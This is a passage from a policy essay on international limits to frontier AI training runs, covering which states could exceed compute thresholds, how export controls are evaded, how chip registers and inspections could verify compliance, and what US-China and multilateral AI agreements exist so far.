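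A much higher threshold would shorten the list of states that a limit has to bind. Colossus 2 could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days if all of it were used, and no site outside the United States in Epoch AI's database could match that. But a limit at that level would permit nearly everything developers can do now, so it would only stop future growth.

### Who could exceed it in a few years

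A state with enough money can join the list fairly quickly. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest planned gigawatt site will take twelve. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a more typical figure for the largest sites of under two years from empty land to operation.

The most likely newcomers to frontier training have either available electricity or developers that have already trained large models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates and the United States as the most competitive places to build data centres. South Korea, Britain and France have such developers, and the *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a scenario project, lists Australia, Malaysia and Japan among the countries planning sites of several hundred megawatts. Europe 2031 expects countries outside the United States, China and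 Europe to have about 11 per cent of the world's computing power by 2031, twice Europe's share. An agreement that added only European states to the United States and China would therefore miss most of the growth outside those two countries.

Getting chips may slow the newcomers more than putting up buildings does. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found that chip production now limits the pace of construction everywhere and that new chip factories take years to build. Every country without a chip industry has to wait for the same few suppliers.

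### States that control an input

Those suppliers are in a handful of places, most of which train no frontier models. closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned market analysis, reports that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It also reports that Japan supplies over 90 per cent of certain chemicals and wafers, and that South Korean companies make about 88 per cent of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Stanford HAI confirms that the Taiwanese company TSMC, the most important link in the supply chain, makes almost every leading AI chip.

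A training limit would change little for the Netherlands, which has no frontier runs to stop, but Dutch export decisions help determine how many other countries can start one. Such decisions matter a lot even to China, which has its own chip industry. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

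Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty alongside Beijing, because most governments don't recognise it as a state and China claims it as a province. It joined the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and an AI agreement might need to give it a similar status or rely on a private arrangement like those Verdier found in the history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### How the list grows by itself

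Suppose nobody builds another data centre. The list of capable states would still grow, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take

10²⁶ / g<sup>t</sup>

after *t* years. The table gives the result for two values of *g*, along with the number of H100s that could do the work in 100 days.

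| Years from now | FLOP needed, g = 3 | H100s | FLOP needed, g = 6 | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 7.7 × 10²² | 22 |

The superintelligence draft prices 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the chips for today's run cost about $900 million. After four years, they would cost $11 million at g = 3, which nearly any government and many universities could afford, and $700,000 at g = 6. For comparison, *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of a 10²³ FLOP run at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

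The most-cited estimate of *g* comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. The 95 per cent range for the halving time was five to fourteen months, which corresponds to a *g* of about 5.3 down to 1.8. At 1.8, the run in the table would still need 2,700 H100s after four years, enough to keep most countries off the list for a while.

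Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, doubt that one number can describe the trend. They tested the period's main innovations on small models and could account for only a small part of the supposed gain. Most of the gain came from switching to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Small models improved much more slowly than the average suggests. If that pattern continues, a state with a few hundred chips will benefit less than the table implies, and a narrow agreement will last longer.

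Both studies measure how well models predict text after their main training. Developers now get much of their improvement outside that training, so the true rate for useful abilities could be higher. The superintelligence draft gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It reports that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, open-weight models it calls near-frontier, took only about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

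The agreement would also affect *g*. Developers find many improvements by running large experiments, which a limit would restrict. A limit would also slow distillation, because outsiders can copy better models only if someone is making them. Outsiders could therefore catch up with a halted leader much more easily than they could pass it. But *g* could rise even under a limit if AI systems do more of the research themselves.

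### Ways around a short list

American export controls show what happens when restrictions cover one country but not its neighbours. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading chip importers as the United States restricted sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that by November 2026 rented foreign chips made up a fifth of China's computing power and a third of what it could use for the most advanced training.

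Some chips also reached China illegally. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

In November 2026 the United States tried to close the rental route without asking the host countries to sign anything. A supplier now needs an American licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, which ChinaTalk puts at about 760 H100s. The rule can cover chips already in place if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

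This partly addresses the problem of third states. The United States can't impose a duty on Malaysia, but it can attach conditions to American technology that Malaysian companies want. But the rule exempts computing that serves only commercial recommendation systems, and ChinaTalk notes that it doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States. Chinese companies have also obtained chips through intermediaries before. Even 760 H100s could perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. That would be enough for a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today in a little over three years if g = 3, or in two years if g = 6.

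Developers can also divide a run among several sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across buildings and campuses as a growing focus of the industry. A threshold on a run's total computation covers this in principle, but if the sites are in different countries, each government sees only a fraction of the work. Ten sites with 2,900 H100s each could together reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 100 days if the connections between them were fast enough. The American rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres. A treaty would need the same provision, and its negotiators would then have to persuade the host governments to share what they know.

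A ban on large training runs could lead whole companies to move. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, and that companies should be willing to pay double American power prices to start a year sooner. A ban would delay large runs indefinitely, so the incentive to leave could be much stronger, and people and model files can move in days.

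The chips would be harder to move. Five American companies own about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from companies like these. American law can bind those owners at home and, to a large extent, at their foreign sites. A developer that moved abroad to escape the limit would need to rent from a company outside that group, which would need new chips from suppliers that are already short of them. I expect a few small laboratories would manage this soon after a ban. A large one would probably need a rich government to sponsor it.

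The last gap is technical rather than geographic, because a training threshold doesn't cover the computation a model uses after training, when it answers questions or works through a task. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that models can gain ability at this stage by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times, and suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the user uses enough computation afterwards. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a hundredfold reduction would equal about four years of progress at g = 3.

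Developers can also start from someone else's model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and soon published its *weights*, the internal numbers that make up the model. Anyone can now train it further for much less than the cost of repeating the original run. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 well below the latest American models in cyber capabilities, so for now this method lets outsiders start near the frontier but behind it. A treaty could count the computation used to train the original model towards the total for any model built on it, but that would put many small modifications over the threshold.

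### How long two or five states would be enough

At a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, an agreement between the United States and China alone would be inadequate from the first day, because a run of that size could take place in Malaysia and probably in several other countries. The agreement is more likely to be adequate at a threshold near the present frontier. Suppose the two countries agree not to exceed 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and an outsider has 29,000 H100s and knows every published technique. The table gives estimates of how many years would pass before the outsider could match the capability of a model trained at that limit in a 100-day run of its own.

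| Annual fall in computation needed | Outsider gets no new chips | Outsider's chips grow 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| g = 1.8 | 6.6 years | 2.6 years |
| g = 3 | 3.6 years | 2.0 years |
| g = 6 | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |

The last column uses the recent growth rate of world sales of AI computing power from Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A rich state starting from a low base could grow faster. At g = 3, the result agrees with the superintelligence draft's guess of a couple of years, though neither figure accounts for a new developer's lack of skill and experience.

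I think a two-state limit near today's frontier would be adequate for about two years, or for three or four if outsiders could get hardly any new chips. For the longer estimate, I assume that *g* stays near 3, that the two members keep their own companies and chips from moving abroad, and that nobody gains much from the computation a model uses after training. If any of these assumptions fails badly, even two years is optimistic.

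Adding three states could extend this or make almost no difference. If they are Britain, France and South Korea, the agreement gains three likely developers but leaves the Emirates, Japan and Malaysia free to build. If they are the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and Taiwan cooperates without joining, the members control nearly all the new chips an outsider would need. That moves the estimate from the last column of the table towards the middle one, or from about two years to three and a half at g = 3.

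Export controls can't do much about chips that outsiders already have. Finke suggests letting members withdraw on four months' notice if an outsider starts to catch up, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. Members could instead lower the threshold and bring in more states before an outsider starts to catch up. Once a dangerous model needs only a few hundred chips, nearly every state with a university computing centre would have to be bound.

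## Who could verify limits on training runs?

If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, each would want inspectors in the other's data centres. Both would probably also want inspectors in Taiwanese and South Korean factories, which make most of the chips and memory that a secret run would need.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: tracking new chips so that none reaches a secret site, checking that chips in known data centres obey the limit, and finding any hidden chips. Each task needs the help of different states and exposes different secrets.

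### Following chips from the factory

Chip accounting resembles the IAEA's safeguards on nuclear material. The factory gives each chip an identity number and enters it in a register. The testing and packaging plants, the shipping company and the data centre that installs the chip then each report when they receive it. Inspectors compare the register with what they find on site, and someone has to explain what happened to any chip that left the factory but never arrived anywhere.

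Inspectors could count most new AI chips at a handful of plants because so few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three firms make high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins this memory to the processor.

Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would therefore have to take part, as would China, which makes its own chips. Dutch and Japanese reports on sales of equipment and materials would help reveal a secret chip factory. Verification at this stage involves more states than the limit does, because several of these producers have no frontier training runs to stop.

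The secrets at risk are mostly commercial. A rival could use production counts and delivery records to learn how well a factory is running and who its customers are. A full register could also reveal how many chips a country's armed forces own.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods by how ready they are and judges that a chip register needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers in known places. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the delay in the reply puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from each server. Ansari quotes an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that chips would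 need better protection against tampering before anyone could trust these reports from a determined state.

A new register would also miss the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. If those chips are about as fast as H100s, 1 per cent of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

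Members would have to declare their existing chips when they joined. If new chips were then tracked successfully, verifiers would need to search for hidden chips only once, because nobody could add to a hidden stock. Planners have given chip factories less attention than data centres. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven would send inspectors to data centres but only three to chip factories.

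### Inspecting declared data centres

At a declared site, inspectors would count the chips, look for signs of tampering and set up cameras to check that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart think countries could start this immediately. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, suggests visits like those under START in its *Summary* of their work. Ansari also rates physical inspection as ready for use, but notes that it requires many staff and that visits alone can't provide continuous monitoring.

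Every state with a large data centre would have to admit inspectors, whether or not it has an AI developer. Malaysia, for example, would be in much the same position as the countries that hosted missiles covered by the INF Treaty.

Inspectors might learn about a site's layout, equipment and security, which matters most where the armed forces use the building. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment now so that they can admit inspectors later. For military computing, they offer what they call a highly speculative idea, which is to pack the chips into shipping containers. Both sides would examine a container at a shared facility, and its owner would then move it to a secret location, where it would keep sending monitoring data.

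Ansari argues for holding the inspectors' equipment to the IAEA's standard, under which tampering doesn't have to be impossible but should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. But even a perfect count of the chips wouldn't show what they are computing.

### Telling training from other work

The same chips can train a model or run a finished one. Verifying a limit on training therefore requires some way to tell these activities apart, or at least to show that no large training run could have taken place.

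One way to verify limits on training runs is to measure a site's power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software using such measurements has recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But the operators in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software on an operator trying to disguise training.

Scher and Thiergart see more promise in restricting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text answers to users, but it would keep the group from joining efficiently in a larger training run. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to anyone's code. Ansari is less hopeful, because newer training methods need much less communication between chips. Harack and colleagues add that such restrictions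 reveal few secrets but slow down permitted work, and that they can make very large runs harder without preventing them.

The most direct check is *compute accounting*. The operator logs every job, and verifiers test whether the log is true, then work out whether the unaccounted-for chip time is enough for a forbidden run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100-days, on the same assumptions as before. Colossus 2 has more than 147 million H100-days in any 100 days, so verifiers would have to account for 98 per cent of its time to rule out such a run there.

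At a site with 100,000 H100s, verifiers would have to account for only 71 per cent of the chips' time. But if an operator could link ten such sites, their combined unexplained time would be enough for a run ten times the limit. Verifiers therefore have to add up the unexplained time across all of an operator's sites, including those in other countries.

A higher threshold, which keeps the list of capable states short, also makes the accounting much easier. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take up nearly all of Colossus 2 for 100 days, so inspectors could tell even from rough records whether the site had enough spare computing capacity for it.

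Detailed logs are much more sensitive than a count of chips. They can reveal a company's customers, the size of its models and its training methods, and a government's logs might reveal intelligence work.

### Checking secret records in a shared data centre

Harack and colleagues describe a way to check such records without handing them over. While the chips run, hardware at the site produces *cryptographic commitments*, short strings of characters that can later be used to verify the code and data without revealing them. The operator then sends the code and data, encrypted, to a second data centre that both sides have inspected and guard together. Computers there confirm that the code and data match the commitments and run tests on them, and the two governments learn only whether the work complied.

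One such test repeats part of a logged training job to see whether it gives the recorded result. Verifiers can repeat just a sample of the log. Suppose an operator at Colossus 2 hid a run of 10²⁶ FLOP behind false records covering 2 per cent of the site's work. If verifiers repeated 150 random, equal slices of the log, the chance that at least one would be false is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent. The chance of detection would be as high only if repeating a false slice always exposed it, which researchers have yet to show against a skilled cheat.

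Some AI chips already have *confidential computing*, security features that hide data even from the machine's owner and can prove which code ran. Ansari notes that the versions he reviewed didn't work across many chips at once, while frontier training runs use thousands. Another option is to put the monitoring hardware in the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world without a processor that both sides trust. Verifiers would still have to check the recordings.

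Harack and colleagues suggest putting the shared data centre in a *neutral host state* that is not closely aligned with either side. The two rivals would jointly control what goes in and out, and each might keep the right to wipe the machines if it feared a theft. The host would gain little power, especially if several countries had such centres and none could threaten to shut down the whole system.

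They think construction of a site that both sides trust could start straight away, but no publicly known method solves all the security problems. Scher and Thiergart, who also want to re-run logged work at such a site, call building one "a tall order". If it proves impossible, several of the best schemes for checking training in secret will fail too.

Automated tests will sometimes give unclear results. An expert could then examine part of the evidence inside the centre and report only yes or no. Because an expert's memory can't be wiped like a computer's, Harack and colleagues consider banning these experts from working for any government or major AI company for some years afterwards. Very few people would see the evidence, and most of the treaty's members would have no citizen among them.

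### Finding what nobody declared

States can use national technical means, such as satellites, to look for secret data centres. Satellites are good at spotting the cooling equipment of large sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A single site would need almost 30,000 of these chips to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, so it should be visible. But if the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the same capability will need only about 1,100 chips after three years, and a site that small looks much like any other building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other two tasks do.

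Intelligence agencies also have informants and intercepted messages, but they often can't share what they know without revealing how they learned it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts national intelligence as one of six layers of verification and notes that it is harder for third parties to check than the other five. A member with no satellites would have to decide whether to believe what a member with satellites reports.

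Ordinary employees may be a better source of information for such members. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes almost ready to use because they need no new technology. An engineer who knew about a forbidden run could report it to an agency or to any member that offered protection. This could fail if few people know about the run, or if those who do stay silent out of loyalty or fear. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but the first left 14 years after the ban took effect.

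### How ready are the methods?

The three most detailed surveys largely agree about which methods states could use now.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at declared sites | Could start immediately | Not one of the six layers | Ready now |
| New monitoring functions in AI chips | Need better protection against tampering | Unsolved technical and security problems | Need research and development |
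| Monitoring devices beside the chips | One version possible in under two years | Can be added to existing chips, but problems remain | Need research and development |
| Re-running logged work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Needs trusted computers and better tests | Needs research and development |
| Whistleblowers | Likely to be effective | Nearly ready; effectiveness unclear | Outside a survey of hardware |

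Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the field is small. Scher and one of Baker's co-authors also worked on Harack's report, and Ansari based his ratings on published work by many of the same people. Baker and colleagues say their working paper has not yet been formally reviewed.

The surveys differ more over what to do in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so a government that badly wanted an agreement could allow more access now. Baker and colleagues want several independent layers of verification, so that a cheat who defeats one may still be caught by another. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which leaves out the small sites that an agreement would have to cover later.

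Ansari's main concern is time. He cites an estimate that new functions in AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Chip production may become too dispersed to impose such functions at some point between 2032 and 2036. Progress has been slow. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that one kind of monitoring device could be designed and tested in under two years, but in April 2026 Ansari reported that nobody had built one and tested it against physical attack.

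Harack and colleagues assessed which kinds of agreement states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. States can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, which include limits on training runs, but they could after five years. By then, they might also be able to verify a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies. They could already verify a project that pools AI resources for a common goal, or an agreement to share chips or knowledge if the giver can tolerate the risk of misuse. The prospects for verifying detailed rules on AI weapons improve only from "very limited" to "limited" over the five years.

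Harack and colleagues make four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training over many small data centres at little cost, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to regulate even those uses in detail. A system that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. But they also assume that specialised AI chips will keep a large advantage over ordinary hardware, and that governments will want the system enough to build it.

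Their five-year timeline is shorter than Ansari's mainly because they rely on security features that some chips already have and on devices outside the chip. A US-Chinese limit near today's frontier would probably be adequate for about two years, which is shorter than either timeline. If the two countries signed soon, they would have to start with inspectors, cameras, chip counts and intelligence. By the time the better methods were ready, the agreement would probably need more members.

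### Who would do the inspecting?

Harack and colleagues distinguish *direct verification*, in which a state or an international agency examines the activity itself, from *indirect verification*, in which it relies on another institution such as a national regulator. Under indirect verification, American regulators would inspect American companies, and an international body would judge whether American law and its enforcement met the agreed standard. Civil aviation and shipping already work roughly this way.

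Indirect verification could include many states quickly. Ansari finds that the methods a national regulator needs, such as checking cloud companies' billing records, are the most mature. Inspected states will probably prefer indirect verification because foreigners see less. But it protects least against a government that is cheating, since that government can tell its regulator to ignore violations.

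*Peer review* is a compromise in which teams of experts from some members examine another member. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, uses it to check its members' laws and enforcement. Peer review could work for AI rules that governments broadly want to follow, but a team that visits occasionally is unlikely to find a hidden training run.

The number of members affects how practical direct verification is. If *n* states all inspect one another, each of them inspects *n* − 1 others, so there are

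n(n − 1)

inspecting relations. Two states have 2, five have 20 and 190 have 35,910. If a central agency does the inspecting, there are only *n*, or 190 in the largest case.

Few of the 190 members would have anything to inspect. Suppose 12 states host all the large data centres. If every member could inspect them, there would still be 12 × 189 = 2,268 inspection relations, compared with 12 for an agency. If only five of the host states did the inspecting, there would be 5 × 11 = 55. A group of five can manage without an agency, but the other 185 members would then have no direct part in the inspections.

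Members also have to monitor the agency itself, and this count doesn't include that monitoring. The agency would have to show its members enough of its work to earn their trust without revealing their secrets. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an AI agreement needs such an agency, though they think institutions are most useful for complicated arrangements among three or more states.

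### Leaks and certificates

The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of governments that see raw data. Suppose each government has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking an inspected state's secrets in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then 3.9 per cent with four governments and about 85 per cent with 189 (1 − 0.99¹⁸⁹). Real risks would be neither equal nor independent. A state worries most about its main rival, which would be one of the inspectors even in the smallest agreement.

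With an agency, only one body receives the data, but its staff come from many countries and a single theft could expose every member's data. The shared data centre offers better protection if it works, because states can join without more people seeing the raw data. Many more states can then receive a result than see the evidence behind it.

A state that inspects nothing could only partly verify a certificate from that centre. With ordinary digital signatures, its experts could confirm that the certificate was genuine, and if the members published the test code, the experts could study what it measured. They could not confirm that the hardware worked as claimed or that the operator had declared all its chips, so the state would have to trust the inspecting states on both points.

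A third country would have some reason to trust the certificates if the inspectors were rivals, as Argentina and Brazil were. But if both rivals wanted to exceed the limit, they could agree to overlook each other's violations, making the certificates worthless. The third country would be safer if its own inspectors or engineers took part, even if they saw only the equipment and none of the secret data.

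Technology could also give more states control over large training runs. Ansari describes proposals, which he rates as speculative, for chips that would start such a run only after several governments had approved it with digital keys. Harack and colleagues point out that if a licence needs every key, each government holding one has a veto. States that import chips may also refuse any system that lets foreigners switch their chips off, a power the IAEA has never had over nuclear plants.

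### Can AI be counted and capped?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think that all such plans rest on a mistake. Arms control counts weapons and caps their number, they argue, but AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with no change in any inventory that an inspector could check. Countries compete over chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and in their view "None of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings." (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument.)

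The argument is strong against rules on how people use AI. Harack and colleagues also find that restrictions on creating a model can't separate its good uses from its bad ones, and they are pessimistic about regulating AI weapons. But a limit on training runs requires inspectors to establish how much computation went into making a model, not to judge what the model is for. Chip time is easy to count when the operator is honest, and cloud companies already bill customers for it.

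Dodge and Hochberg would rather have the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access. They want controls to cover even "the chips already in the wild", which would require much of the same tracking as a treaty. They cite smuggling and foreign rental as evidence that current controls are being evaded. These cases count against their own policy too, but they also show how far governments are from a reliable chip register. The main difference between the two approaches is that a treaty would also limit American training runs.

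Other parts of the objection are harder to answer. Nobody can usefully cap engineering talent, and a finished model can be copied, so a limit has to stop the run before the model exists. The related argument Ansari takes most seriously comes from a sceptic named Mueller, who says AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling such computing everywhere. If developers could train frontier models on ordinary, scattered machines, counting specialised chips would no longer be enough. Ansari thinks this could happen within a decade.

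Dodge and Hochberg also make the political argument that American companies would obey a treaty because American courts would enforce it, while the Chinese government would ignore it. Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for states determined to hide violations, so their methods might expose such cheating. Someone would still have to act on the evidence, and Dodge and Hochberg point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and didn't stop it.

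## What have governments agreed on AI so far, and which states took part?

Governments have signed declarations about AI, set up a scientific panel, opened a human rights treaty for signature and arranged for some of their experts to test models together. The United States and China have also agreed to hold talks and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Nearly all of this belongs to the decision stage. No international agreement limits the size of a training run or provides for foreign inspections of data centres.

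### The AI summits

The first AI summit met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together, which led to a regular scientific report by experts from about 30 countries. The declaration imposed no legal duties.

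The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closer to setting a limit. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed to work out the point at which a model's risks would become severe. China took part but didn't sign. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below set thresholds. But the promise is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

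In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed another voluntary declaration.

As the number of endorsements grew, the summits' focus moved from catastrophic risk towards economic development and access to AI. This shift is poor evidence for the breadth-depth trade-off, because the host government chose each agenda and the 28 countries at Bletchley hadn't promised anything binding either.

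### The United Nations dialogue and panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to all UN members, and the Assembly set the first two for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and report every year on the evidence about AI's risks and benefits. The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it. Neither body deals with military AI.

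In February 2026, 117 states in the Assembly voted to approve the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The forum with the most members therefore lacks the support of the United States, which has more AI computing power than any other country.

The panel could still help countries without AI laboratories by giving them an account of the evidence that neither the United States nor China wrote. But there is no agreed limit for it to monitor, and it couldn't check compliance with one because it has no right to demand data from companies or governments.

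### The Council of Europe's treaty

The first binding treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union. Its members negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence with the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico, but China took no part.

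Any state that took part in the negotiations may sign the convention. Other states, including China, can join only after it is in force, and only if all the existing parties agree to invite them.

The negotiators narrowed the convention mainly by limiting the activities it covers. Under Article 3, each party must apply the rules to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party must "address" the risks but may use its own measures instead of the convention's rules. American negotiators had wanted to leave private companies out unless a state opted to include them. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and the convention does not cover national defence.

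The convention also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption is less noticed but matters more for training runs, because developers train a model before they release it. Most training runs would therefore be exempt even in a country that applied every rule to its companies.

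Each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done. It must also have a national body to oversee compliance, and the parties meet in a conference to discuss how the convention is working. These arrangements resemble the indirect verification that Harack and colleagues describe, but no international body carries out inspections.

The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By mid-2025, more than a dozen states and the European Union had signed, and none had ratified. Those totals are over a year old and may well have risen. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but President Trump's opposition to international regulation makes American ratification unlikely for now.

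### Institutes that test models together

In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed a network of government institutes that test advanced AI models. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In joint exercises, institutes have run the same tests on a model in different languages and compared the results, which shows how far one country can rely on another's findings. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name and now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science.

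China isn't a member of the network, but others can examine Chinese models when a company publishes the weights. For example, the United States and Britain didn't need China's permission to assess Kimi K3, just as a state doesn't need permission to watch another's missile base by satellite. Tests can show what a model can do, but not how much computation went into it. Institutes also usually need the developer's agreement to test a model before release. The network could supply expertise to a future inspection agency, but its members have no authority to inspect one another.

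### What the United States and China put in writing

The United States and China, which have the most to limit, have dealt with each other separately. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade talks, lead it. They had held a first session by late September, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement relayed in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

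Both governments published statements after Xi's visit to Washington that month. The White House text quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) closely matches the Chinese account in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). According to both, the two countries would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one uses "artificial intelligence".

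Neither China nor the United States published much more about their AI channel. The Chinese statement filled a single page, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and mentioned a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. Some observers compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. New START listed the events that required notification and set deadlines for giving it. Without such a list, a government whose laboratory had caused an accident could decide that the accident didn't require notification.

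Bessent has since described topics the two sides might discuss, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet. These are the plans of one American official, and the September statements don't commit either country to them.

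### What officials said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Bessent made a more specific claim the next day, telling the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry wrote only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

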